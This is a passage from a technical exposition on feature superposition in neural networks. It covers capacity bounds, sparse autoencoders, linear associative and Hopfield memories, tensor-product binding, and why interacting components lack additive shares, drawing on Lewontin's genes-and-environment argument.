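The trade-off between composition and superposition depends on how many features can occur together. To represent 100 features in any combination, a layer of on-or-off units needs 100 units. If at most two features are ever present, there are only 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 combinations, and 13 units have enough patterns for all of them. But if the patterns are assigned arbitrarily, reading them generally requires something like a lookup table. The toy model's arrangements lie between these extremes, since features can occur together to a limited extent and a simple readout still works most of the time.

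Olah also uses the 16-unit local code to warn against relying on linear probes. A probe can detect "red" perfectly by adding up the units for red circles, red squares and so on. Yet the code has a separate unit for each coloured shape, and Olah doubts that it has a feature for red.

### Mixed responses from other causes

Many units in trained networks respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers call these units polysemantic. Feature superposition is a popular explanation, but there are at least four others.

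One reason a unit may respond to several features is that the features are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the units, as in the two-unit code. This arrangement can be useful. To multiply two numbers x and y, for example, a network can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4, with some units responding to the sum and others to the difference. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find units that respond to both, although there are only two quantities and two dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and others showed in 2024 that random starting weights can also attach two features to one unit, even when there are units to spare, and that pressure towards sparse activity can keep them there.

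Another explanation is that the encoding is nonlinear. For instance, a unit might represent one property at low activation and an unrelated one at high activation. Its responses would look mixed, but no list of directions, however long, would separate the two properties.

The network may also have memorised arbitrary patterns that do not break down into features. In the five-unit alphabet, each letter has its own pattern of +1s and −1s, and the third unit might be positive for about half the letters, which need not have anything else in common. A network that stored unrelated facts in this way would have polysemantic units but nothing worth calling a feature.

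Finally, the unit may represent a single concept that the researcher does not recognise. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might see a unit that tracks entropy become more active both when a gas warms and when two gases mix, and conclude that it was responding to two unrelated things.

### What would count as evidence

In a toy model, researchers choose the features, so they can check which ones the network represents. Nobody has a list of features to check against for a language model. Finding more features than dimensions would be conclusive evidence of feature superposition, and not merely of spreading, if each feature could be recovered from the activations even on inputs where several are present.

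Two features whose directions overlap can still be read out without crosstalk. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that the direction that adds a feature to the activations can differ from the direction that reads it out. Suppose that "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1), which overlap. A readout along (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and a readout along (0, 1) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". Crosstalk is unavoidable with linear readouts only when features outnumber dimensions.

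*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two standards for recovering a feature. A feature meets the weaker standard if a plane separates the activations where it is present from those where it is absent, and the stronger one if a linear readout recovers it to within a fixed error. Under the weaker standard, the gap between "present" and "absent" can be arbitrarily small, and the next layer may then be unable to compute even the AND of two such features.

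They also proved that if a layer with random weights is sufficiently wide and only a few of its on-or-off inputs are on at once, a linear readout can, with high probability, recover the AND of every pair of inputs. There may be far more pairs than units. Nobody trained the layer to compute these ANDs, and nothing later in the network uses them, so a count of readable properties doesn't show how many the network uses. It is also necessary to compare the trained network with a random one, and to change the activation along a feature's direction and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

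Current evidence from language models falls short of this. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the summed activations of three early-layer units distinguished one compound word almost perfectly from other pairings of its parts, though each unit also responded to unrelated phrases. This is hard to explain if each unit simply responds to a few whole phrases. But Shi and colleagues note that the units might instead represent smaller features that the compound word combines. The study also did not try to count whether the features outnumbered the units.

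Lists of the inputs that activate a unit most strongly are even weaker evidence. In 2021, Bolukbasi and others found coherent themes in such lists about as often for random directions as for trained units, according to Shi and colleagues.

### How many features a layer can hold

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, in which each feature adds a fixed vector to the activations, from linear accessibility, in which a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature. Earlier work had often treated the two as one claim. Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility, which requires a wider layer.

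Suppose that a layer has m dimensions and n features, that at most k features are active at once with strengths between −1 and 1, and that each readout may be wrong by at most ε. If no two feature directions have a dot product larger than ε/k in magnitude, the total crosstalk in any readout is at most k × ε/k = ε. Random directions satisfy this condition once m reaches roughly k² log n / ε². Garg and colleagues proved that the required m grows almost as fast as k² for any choice of directions and linear readouts, so no choice can do much better than random directions.

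A nonlinear readout can work with a smaller width. It can search for the combination of features that produces the observed activations with the smallest total strength. Compressed sensing, the mathematical study of such problems, shows that a width of about k log(n/k) is then enough. In both cases, the number of possible features can grow exponentially with the width if k stays fixed.

The k² result holds for every possible set of active features, including sets whose crosstalk all has the same sign. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, required the guarantee to hold only with high probability for any one set. A width of about k log n is then enough, even for a linear readout, because positive and negative crosstalk largely cancel.

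For a million features, ten of them active, with an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formulas in the two proofs show that about 25,800 dimensions are enough for the guarantee for every set (39 features per dimension), while about 1,530 are enough for the guarantee for one set (650 features per dimension). Increasing the number of active features to 20 quadruples the first width but only doubles the second. Smaller widths may also be enough. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* found a similar gap for a ReLU readout of on-or-off features, which can handle on the order of m/log n active features if they occur at random, but only about √m in the worst case.

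Garg and colleagues also showed that adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU to each linear readout barely changes the worst case. This is consistent with the 120° example, where ReLU made the readouts correct whenever only one feature was present, but not when features occurred together. ReLU lowers the average error when features rarely occur together, but a worst-case guarantee has to cover those cases too.

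Computing new features requires more units than storing existing ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of logical tasks, a network with m units can compute at most about m²/log m features. This is because the weights have to specify which features to compute, and there are only m² weights between two layers of m units. Shi and colleagues caution that the limit applies to a network design that must be able to perform any task in a large family, and that one particular task may need fewer units. In one such case, Hänni and colleagues constructed a layer that computes the AND of every pair of inputs with far fewer units than pairs. Each unit responds when at least two inputs in a random subset are on, and averaging the units connected to both inputs in a pair gives the AND of that pair.

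### Sparse autoencoders

The capacity results assume that the directions are known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for trained networks, where researchers have to estimate the directions as well as the strengths. A sparse autoencoder does both. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activation vector x from a large dictionary of directions d_i, using only a few at a time:

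f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

The vectors e_i read out the strengths f_i, and c_i and b are biases. Training reduces the sum of the squared difference between x and x̂ and a penalty on the total strength of the active features.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Raising or lowering features changed the model's output in ways that matched their apparent meaning, which is evidence that at least some of these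 directions influence what the model does.

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary in advance, so it is not a count of the model's features. About 65% of the 34 million features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Good scores can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points during training scored nearly as well as normal ones on several standard tests.

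The training objective also affects which features a dictionary learns. Suppose a network represents "green" and "square" as two perpendicular vectors of length 1. A dictionary with both features needs a total strength of 2 to represent a green square. A dictionary with a single "green square" feature, also of length 1, needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41, to produce the same vector. Because the objective penalises total strength, it favours the combined feature if green squares are common. The dictionary may then describe what Olah calls a compositional code as if it were a local one.

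Vompa identifies another limit of standard sparse autoencoders. They read out each feature's strength in one step, with a linear map and a ReLU, so they have roughly the capacity of a linear readout. A language model has many layers and could in principle recover features by repeated correction, so it might pack them too densely for a one-step autoencoder to recover. Vompa proposes an autoencoder that refines its estimates over several steps, and finds that it recovers features that the one-step kind misses.

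Sparse autoencoders may also reveal similarities that raw activations hide. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, considered two networks that represent the same features along different random directions. A common measure of similarity gives them a score of roughly the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, or about 0.1 for 1,000 features in 100 dimensions. Two networks that share only some features can score higher if they compress their features less. In simulations, comparing the recovered features instead of the raw activations brought the score close to 1. Liu and colleagues found a similar but smaller improvement in trained vision and language models, as feature superposition would predict, though the result depends on how faithfully the autoencoders recover the features.

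All of this assumes a linear encoding in which each feature has one direction and few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder will produce a dictionary whether or not the network meets these conditions, so finding one does not confirm them. If the conditions hold, each feature adds f_i d_i to the reconstructed activation vector, and a group's contribution is the sum of its features' contributions. But the reconstruction may omit up to 35% of the variance, and the contributions may not remain additive after the next nonlinear step. In the 120° example, B adds the same vector to the activations whether or not A is present, but after ReLU it lowers the readout for A by 0.5 if A is present and does not change it if A is absent.

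## Linear memories, where each item's contribution can be calculated

Items can share every weight in a network and still make separate contributions to its output. This happens in the linear associative memory, a model from 1972 that stores pairs of patterns. Each pair consists of a key x, which serves as the cue, and a pattern y that the network should produce in response. The whole memory is one matrix of weights:

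W = Σ y_k x_kᵀ

The term y_k x_kᵀ is an outer product, a table in which the number in row i and column j is entry i of y_k times entry j of x_k. Storing a pair this way follows Hebb's rule with a learning rate of 1. If the patterns contain no zeros, every pair changes every weight, so the pairs are completely superposed.

To recall something, the network multiplies W by a cue x. Since x_kᵀx is the dot product of a stored key and the cue, this gives:

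Wx = Σ y_k (x_k · x)

Each stored pair adds its own pattern y_k to the output, scaled by how well its key matches the cue. This contribution depends only on the pair and the cue. The effect of any subset of pairs is the sum of their contributions, so each contribution is an additive share of the output, with a separate value for each output unit.

Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, wrote the recalled output as the sum of the wanted pattern and one term for each of the other stored pairs. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, proposed much the same model. Its memory traces "add together in storage, they are not separated", and their joint effect is exactly the sum of their separate effects. Anderson regarded linearity as an approximation to real neurons. In one experiment, nerve fibres from a monkey's palm fired in proportion to how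 far a probe indented the skin. But some cells in visual cortex responded far more strongly to both eyes together than the sum of their responses to each eye, so the model's linear equation would fail for them.

### Two pairs, then three

Suppose that a memory with four input units and two output units stores these pairs:

- x₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 with y₁ = (1, 1)
- x₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 with y₂ = (1, −1)

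Adding the two outer products gives a matrix W with rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Recall is exact because the keys have length 1 and are at right angles, so Wx₁ = (1, 1) and Wx₂ = (1, −1).

Half of the weights are 0, but both pairs changed all eight of them. The weight from the second input to the first output, for example, received +0.5 from pair 1 and −0.5 from pair 2. Someone who saw only the finished matrix might conclude that this weight had never changed.

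With a third pair, x₃ = (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 and y₃ = (−1, 1), recall is no longer exact, because x₃ has a dot product of 0.5 with each of the other two keys. The table shows what each pair contributes.

| Cue | From pair 1 | From pair 2 | From pair 3 | Recalled | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| x₂ | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, −1) |
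| x₃ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The error in every row has a known source. Subtracting y₃x₃ᵀ from the weights removes pair 3 completely and makes recall from x₁ and x₂ exact again. The order in which pairs are stored or removed makes no difference.

The output is also a sum over weights, since each weight adds its value times the activation of its input unit. Losing one weight therefore removes a fixed amount from the response to a given cue, and it affects all the pairs that use that weight. Kohonen studied memories with only a random selection of the possible connections. In one simulation, 140 input elements had 4,000 random connections, compared with 19,600 in a full matrix. The memory stored two patterns and could reconstruct most of either one from a similar cue.

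### The same weights from different items

The first W, with rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), could have come from other pairs. Storing (1, 0) with the key (1, 0, 1, 0), and (0, 1) with the key (0, 1, 0, 1), produces the same matrix. The two memories give the same response to every cue, but their stored pairs contribute differently. In the memory that stored x₁ and x₂, the response (1, 1) to x₁ comes entirely from pair 1. In the other memory, its first pair contributes (1, 0) and its second contributes (0, 1).

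This is an instance of what *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (2017) calls the rotation problem. If the columns of Y are the output patterns and the columns of X are the keys, then W = YXᵀ. For any invertible matrix R of the right size:

YXᵀ = (YR)(R⁻¹Xᵀ)

The right-hand side describes a different set of pairs with the same total. An extra condition can sometimes single out one set, such as requiring all the keys to be at right angles to each other and all the outputs to be as well. Both sets in the example meet this condition, which is possible because the two pairs in each set are equally strong. If the network had stored pair 1 at twice the strength of pair 2, only one set with that total would meet the condition, but an observer would still have to know that the original patterns were at right angles.

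The matrix doesn't even determine how many pairs were stored. The matrix for all three pairs has only two rows, and any two-row matrix is the sum of two outer products, one for each row, so it could equally be a memory of two pairs.

The ambiguity is less severe if each item links three patterns instead of two. The total is then a three-dimensional array of numbers. According to *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2016), under mild conditions there is only one way to decompose such an array into the smallest possible number of terms, apart from the order of the terms. For a matrix, the decomposition is unique only if there is a single term or extra constraints are imposed.

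A pair in a linear memory therefore has a definite share of each response, but nobody can calculate that share from the weights alone. The calculation requires a record of that pair but not of the others. Anyone who knows x₃ and y₃, and knows that the network stored them once at full strength, can calculate what pair 3 contributes to any response and remove it.

One also cannot tell from the weights whether the record is correct. Subtracting the true pair 1 from the first W leaves recall from x₂ exact and reduces recall from x₁ to zero. If someone instead subtracts the outer product of (1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), wrongly believing that the network had stored that pair, both real memories are damaged, and the network returns (0, 1) for x₁ and (0, −1) for x₂.

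In *TANSAR*, Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) built a memory of this kind for editing the facts that a language model uses. It keeps a registry of every key, output and strength beside the matrix, which makes exact attribution and deletion possible. With 1,000 input and 1,000 output units, the matrix has a million weights and each pair takes 2,000 numbers to record, so the registry is larger than the matrix once it holds more than 500 pairs. Ordinary trained networks have no registry, so recovering individual memories from their weights requires other methods.

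### How much crosstalk matters

Crosstalk is the sum of the terms from every pair except the one the cue is meant to recall. In the example, the crosstalk for x₁ is (−0.5, 0.5). Kohonen noted that crosstalk can have the same sign as the correct output or the opposite sign, so it may strengthen a response as well as distort it.

Crosstalk can be larger than the correct output without causing a mistake. Abdulla and colleagues stored 4,096 pairs with random keys in 1,024 dimensions, giving every correct output a length of 1. The crosstalk had an average squared length of 4, so its length was typically about 2. The stored output closest to the response was still the correct one every time, because the crosstalk pointed in a roughly random direction and very little of it pointed towards any particular wrong output.

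Items with similar keys interfere more with each other. When the keys shared components, as keys for facts on related topics would, the average squared crosstalk rose to 17.3 and accuracy fell to 99.5%. Subtracting the average key from every key reduced the squared crosstalk to 10.2 and brought accuracy back to 100%.

Similarity also determines the side effects of deletion. Removing pair m changes the response to another key x_j by exactly −(x_j · x_m) y_m, so a key at right angles to x_m is unaffected. In tests with 1,024 pairs, deleting one changed the response to a typical remaining key by 1–2%. For the most similar remaining key, the average change was 8% with random keys and 16–18% with related keys. The stored output closest to the response stayed the same in every case.

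An item's exact share of the total can be a poor guide to whether it matters. Abdulla and colleagues divided the length of the largest contribution by the sum of the lengths of all the contributions. With 4,096 pairs in the memory, this ratio was only 0.5–1% even when the cue was a stored key. The correct pair made by far the largest contribution, but thousands of small contributions made up most of the total, even though they largely cancelled each other out. Restricting the comparison to the 32 best-matching keys raised the ratio to 8–26%.

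### Capacity under different criteria

The number of pairs a linear memory can hold depends on what counts as successful recall. If crosstalk must be zero, the keys have to be at right angles to each other, so a memory with d input units can hold at most d pairs. Allowing some crosstalk raises this limit only a little. Abdulla and colleagues proved that if the outputs are at right angles to each other and the average squared crosstalk must not exceed ε², the memory can hold at most d(1 + ε²) pairs, whatever keys are used. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 1,250 pairs.

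The capacity is much greater if the memory only has to select the right answer from a list of stored outputs. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, studied n random pairs in d dimensions. The score of a candidate answer is its dot product with the response. The correct answer scores about 1, while the wrong answers have random scores with a typical size of √n/d. The highest of n such scores is about √(2 log n) times the typical size, where log is the natural logarithm. It reaches 1 when:

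d² = 2n log n

Barnfield and colleagues proved that this is the exact limit for large memories. Some choice of weights can almost always retrieve all the pairs if their number is below the limit, but no choice can if it is above. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) found the same limit by analysing a simplified version of the problem. The plain sum of outer products needs d² to exceed 8n log n, because recall has to succeed for every pair, including the few with unusually low scores. For d = 1,000, the formulas give about 46,500 pairs for the best possible weights and 13,200 for the plain sum.

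To approach the higher limit, Barnfield and colleagues reserved a small fraction of the dimensions for repairs. They stored all the pairs in the other dimensions, found those that the memory retrieved wrongly or by only a narrow margin, and stored these again in the reserved part. The strength of each repair depends on how badly the rest of the memory interferes with that pair. The finished matrix is still a sum of outer products, but a pair's own term no longer measures the effect of storing it, because without that pair some of the others would have needed different repairs. The plain sum uses the weights less efficiently, but each pair's term in it does not depend on the other pairs.

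### The two figures for Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network is an associative memory in which each pattern serves as its own key. It has N units with activations of +1 or −1, and every unit connects to every other. The weights are again a sum of outer products, one for each stored pattern, divided by N. The network starts from a cue and updates one unit at a time, setting it to the sign of its net input, until nothing changes. The calculation above therefore gives each pattern's contribution to the net inputs, but not to the thresholded activations.

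Published estimates of the capacity of a Hopfield network with N units include about 0.14N and about 0.18N patterns. The textbook by Hertz, Krogh and Palmer shows that the higher estimate limits errors at the first update, while the lower one also accounts for the further errors these cause. When the network is in a stored state, the net input to each unit is the correct value, +1 or −1, plus crosstalk from the other patterns. For p random patterns, the crosstalk has a typical size of √(p/N), and it reverses the unit if it exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. At p = 0.185N, this happens to 1% of the units at the first update. Those reversals change the net inputs of other units, which may then reverse too. Above 0.138N, the errors spread until the final state bears little or no resemblance to the stored pattern. Just below this limit, about 0.4% of the units are wrong at first, and about 1.6%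 by the time the network settles.

| What the network must do | Maximum number of patterns | For N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 99% of units correct at the first update | 0.185N | 185 |
| Settle close to the stored pattern | 0.138N | 138 |
| Recall most patterns without any error | N / (2 log N) | about 72 |
| Recall every pattern without any error | N / (4 log N) | about 36 |

If small errors are acceptable, 0.138N is thus the better estimate of how many patterns the network can usefully store. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, had found a limit of about 0.14N with methods from the physics of magnets. They also identified a lower threshold of 0.05N. The network has an energy, a quantity that its updates never increase, and below 0.05N the stored patterns are the states with the lowest energy. Between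 the two thresholds, the patterns are still stable, but other states have lower energy.

Some stable states are mixtures that the network never stored. One kind takes the majority value of three stored patterns at each unit. Hertz and colleagues show that, in this state, each of the three patterns contributes half of its own value to every net input, with crosstalk from the other stored patterns. Like the confabulations that Hinton and colleagues described, the mixture has no trace of its own, but the contributions of the three patterns can still be calculated. These contributions are additive in the net input but not in the unit's output, which keeps only the sign and so loses the size of each contribution.

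Orthogonal patterns eliminate crosstalk, but storing N of them in a network of N units makes it useless as a memory. Their outer products add up to a matrix in which each unit connects only to itself, so the network stays in whatever state it starts from. Every complete set of N orthogonal patterns gives this same matrix. With a record of the patterns, we could still calculate each one's contribution to any net input, even though the weights don't show which set the network stored.

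### Tensor products and vector-symbolic sums

The same kind of sum can represent structure in a layer's activity. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, treated a string such as "ab" as a set of roles (first letter, second letter) and fillers (a, b), each represented by a vector. Each role is bound to its filler by taking their outer product, also called a tensor product, and the sum of these products represents the string. The roles act as keys and the fillers as outputs.

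Multiplying the sum by a role vector r_i recovers its filler plus crosstalk from the others. Relative to the correct filler, the filler of role j has this weight:

(r_j · r_i) / (r_i · r_i)

Smolensky also proved that crosstalk is avoidable whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Each role then has an unbinding vector that recovers only that role's filler, like the readout directions that separated "cat" from "happy".

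This method also works for the three-pair memory above. The cue (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1) has a dot product of 1 with x₁ and 0 with both x₂ and x₃, so it recalls (1, 1) exactly. All three stored outputs can still be recovered despite the crosstalk. But finding this cue requires knowing all three keys, and storing a fourth pair might make a different cue necessary, even though pair 1's contribution to the output for a given cue never depends on the other pairs.

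Some information about grouping can be lost even if every binding is recoverable, as happened in the compositional code for coloured shapes. The strings "ab" and "cd" produce the same total activity as "ad" and "cb". Someone who knows that the layer received "ab" and "cd" can still calculate what each string contributed, but the activity alone could have come from either pair. Smolensky pointed out that a different choice of roles, such as "is followed by b", avoids this ambiguity.

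Tensor products grow quickly, since binding two vectors of 1,000 entries takes a million units. Vector-symbolic architectures, a related family of models, compress each binding to the length of the original vectors. One method multiplies a role vector and a filler vector, both made of +1s and −1s, entry by entry. Multiplying the result by the role vector recovers the filler, because each of the role vector's entries squared is 1. If the layer holds a sum of bindings, the same multiplication gives the right filler plus one noise-like term for each other binding. Each binding again makes a separate contribution, unless the model thresholds or rescales the sum.

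Smolensky observed that, with a few qualifications, a fully linear network behaves the same way whether its code is local or distributed, because a linear transformation converts one version into the other. Each stored item therefore makes the same contribution in both versions. Damage to a single unit still has different effects in the two versions, so the units' contributions differ. The equivalence does not hold for networks with nonlinear units.

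### Modern Hopfield networks

A modern Hopfield network stores its patterns separately. *Neural Computation Without Slots* (Bhandarkar and McClelland, 2025) describes the original version, in which each pattern has its own memory unit and is stored in the connections into and out of that unit. Each pattern spans many input units, but no two patterns share a weight, so deleting a memory unit removes exactly one memory and leaves the weights for the others unchanged.

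To recall a pattern, each memory unit computes a score for how well its stored pattern matches the cue. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score, usually after multiplying the score by a constant, and divides each result by their total. The output is the sum of the stored patterns, weighted by these fractions. If the patterns compared with the cue (the keys) differ from the patterns being summed, this is the same calculation as attention in language models.

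The division makes each contribution depend on every stored pattern. Suppose three patterns have values of 3, 1 and 1 before the division. Their fractions are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Deleting the third pattern changes the other two fractions to 0.75 and 0.25. The first pattern now contributes more, although its own weights and its match with the cue have not changed. In a linear memory, deleting one pair leaves the contributions of the others unchanged, even though the pairs share all their weights.

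The advantage of softmax is its accuracy. Abdulla and colleagues compared linear and softmax memories on questions that require several facts in succession, with about 3,450 stored facts, 1,024 dimensions and noisy cues. The full linear readout did little better than chance, while a sufficiently sharp softmax retrieved almost every fact.

Bhandarkar and McClelland studied a version closer to the brain, where a memory probably depends on a small group of neurons that also serve other memories. In their K-winner network, the K memory units that respond most strongly to a new pattern all move their weights part of the way towards it. For example, if the weights move halfway each time, a unit that learns pattern A and then pattern B ends up with half of B and a quarter of A. In simulations, this network retained old memories better than a version with one unit per memory and the same fixed capacity,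 but retained the most recent ones slightly less well. However, the trace of A now depends on what the network learned afterwards. Earlier patterns also change the weights that determine which units learn a new pattern, so removing one early memory could change where the network stored all the later ones.

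## Why nonlinear encoding leaves components without separate shares

A stored item's contribution depends on the other items in a softmax memory but not in a linear one. The contribution of a unit or direction can likewise depend on the others or be independent of them, and one test works for all three kinds of component.

### Additivity and interaction

The test requires a list of components and a baseline state for each, such as an activation of 0 for a unit or absence for a stored item. Let f(S) be the output when the components in a set S are present and the rest are at baseline. The output is additive if each component i has a number c_i such that, for every subset S:

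f(S) = f(∅) + Σ c_i, summed over every i in S

Here f(∅) is the output with every component at baseline, and the numbers c_i are the additive shares. If the shares exist, they are unique, because the subset containing only component i gives c_i = f(i) − f(∅).

The interaction of two components is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting their separate effects:

I(i, j) = f(ij) − f(i) − f(j) + f(∅)

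With two components, the output is additive exactly when their interaction is 0. With more than two, every pair must have zero interaction whichever other components are on. Suppose a unit fires only when three inputs are all on. Starting from baseline, no pair of inputs has any interaction, because turning on one or two inputs does nothing. Once the third input is on, the other two have an interaction of 1. Fully checking 20 components means testing about a million subsets, so researchers can rarely prove that a network's output is additive, though one nonzero interaction is enough to show that it isn't.

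### Two threshold units

The table compares the OR and AND units described earlier with a linear unit whose weights are both 0.5. In each case, both inputs start on and the output is 1.

| Unit | Output with one input on | Loss from removing one input | Loss from removing both | Interaction | Shapley value of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
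| Linear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Someone who removed one input at a time would conclude that neither input matters to the OR unit. The same test on the AND unit credits each input with the whole output, so the losses add up to 2 even though the output is only 1.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a coalition's gains among its members, avoids this double counting. A component's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the components could join. In the OR unit, the first input to join adds 1 and the second adds 0. In the AND unit, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so its value is 1/2 in both units.

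Shapley values always add up to the total effect, but they don't distinguish between these units. Removing an input with a Shapley value of 1/2 halves the output only in the linear unit. An input that affects the output can even have a Shapley value of 0. If a unit computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is on, turning on the first input raises the output to 1 and turning on the second lowers it back to 0. These effects cancel when averaged over both orders, so both inputs have a value of 0, although switching either one always changes the output.

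### Encoding, readout and learning

In these examples the interaction arises when a unit responds to its inputs, but it can also be present in the encoding itself. Suppose a network represents two independent random bits, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, by setting unit 1 to a XOR b and unit 2 to b.

| a | b | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
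| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Whether unit 1 is on or off, a is 1 in one case and 0 in the other. Unit 2 copies b, which is unrelated to a. So neither unit alone provides any information about a, but together they provide the full bit, because a is 1 exactly when the two units differ. The Shapley value would assign half a bit to each unit, but nobody could read that half bit from the unit itself.

This encoding is nonlinear because the effect of a on the activations depends on b. Turning a on changes the two activations by (1, 0) if b is 0 and by (−1, 0) if b is 1, so no single direction represents a. No weighted sum of the two activations, with or without a threshold, recovers a for all four combinations of a and b. A researcher who looked only for linearly encoded features would therefore find b but miss a.

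A nonlinear readout can make components interact even when the encoding is linear. In the earlier linear memory of two pairs, the cue (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 matches both keys equally well, and each pair contributes 0.5 to the net input of the first output unit. If that unit has a threshold of 0.75, it fires only when the memory holds both pairs, as in AND. With a threshold of 0.25, either pair is enough, as in OR. The traces in the weights are the same in both cases, and each pair still has an additive share of 0.5 in the net input. Only the thresholded output lacks these shares, so measuring the net input instead recovers them.

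Learning can cause interaction even when the encoding and the readout are both linear. In the earlier delta-rule example, either lesson alone would raise the weight to 0.5, but both together raise it only to 0.75, so the interaction is 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25. Nobody could discover this interaction by studying the trained network alone, because the weight multiplies its input like any other weight.

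### What interaction takes away

A nonlinear function can still have separate shares, as long as its components do not interact. Suppose the output is x² + √y and the baseline for both components is 0. If x = 3 and y = 4, the output is 9 + 2 = 11, and setting x to 0 removes 9 whatever the value of y. Any sum of curved functions, one for each component, is additive in this way.

Whether an interaction exists depends partly on what counts as a component. If the 3 in this example came from two sources with strengths of 1 and 2, their separate squares would account for only 5 of the 9. The remaining 4 would come from the interaction between the sources.

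Whether two components interact can also depend on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose the output is 1 at baseline, 2 with the first component, 3 with the second and 6 with both. The interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, but it disappears on a log scale because log 2 + log 3 = log 6. Rescaling cannot remove the interaction from OR or AND. Whichever two numbers represent "on" and "off", either input of an OR unit produces the whole change by itself, and the second adds nothing.

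The range of inputs tested also matters. A ReLU unit is additive as long as its net input stays positive, so tests that never push the net input below 0 will detect no interaction. The shares they produce won't hold for inputs that do push it below 0.

Nonlinear encoding leaves components without separate shares only if the components interact on the chosen scale and within the range of conditions that matter. No single list of shares then gives the effect of every subset of components, but each specified intervention still has a definite effect. In an OR unit, turning input 1 off when both inputs are on changes the output by 0, and turning it on when both are off changes the output by 1. Neither number is the share of input 1 in every context.

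### Bricklayers and genes

Geneticists met this problem when they tried to work out how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974) argued that if causes interact, nobody can assign them quantitative shares of an individual event. If two men lay bricks, we can measure what each contributed to the wall by counting bricks. But if one man only mixes mortar for the other to use, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would not give their shares. The two bricklayers' contributions add together, while those of the mixer and the bricklayer combine more like the inputs to an AND unit.

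Biologists commonly respond by analysing variation instead. The analysis of variance divides the differences within a population into parts associated with genotype and with environment, a part due to their interaction, and random error. Lewontin objected that this replaces the original question with another, whose answer depends on which genotypes and environments are common.

A small example shows how large this dependence can be. Suppose that plants of two genotypes grow in cold or warm soil, with no link between genotype and soil. They all reach 10 cm, except that genotype 2 reaches 20 cm in warm soil. The shares of the variance are then:

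| Population | Genotype | Environment | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half genotype 2, half in warm soil | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half genotype 2, 90% in warm soil | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 90% genotype 2, half in warm soil | 9% | 82% | 9% |

Plants in all three populations develop by the same AND rule, growing the extra 10 cm only if they have both genotype 2 and warm soil. Most of the variance is attributed to whichever factor varies more evenly. Lewontin also pointed out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. In the first population the variance is 18.75, but it rises to 25 if all the plants grow in warm soil.

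If genetic and environmental effects add, the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, and the analysis can estimate it from any population that contains both. Lewontin warned against inferring that effects add from a small measured interaction, because a population usually covers only a narrow range of environments. Experiments can cover a wider range. Lewontin replotted data on the survival of fruit fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few versions did badly at every temperature. Survival of most others varied with temperature, and the curves often crossed, so the best version at one temperature was not the best at another.

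The philosopher Elliott Sober took up the argument in a 1988 article on apportioning causal responsibility. He contrasted genes and environment with the forces on a particle in Newtonian physics. A physicist can calculate the gravitational force on the particle without knowing the electrical force, and vice versa, and the total force is their sum. Sober also distinguished how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made.

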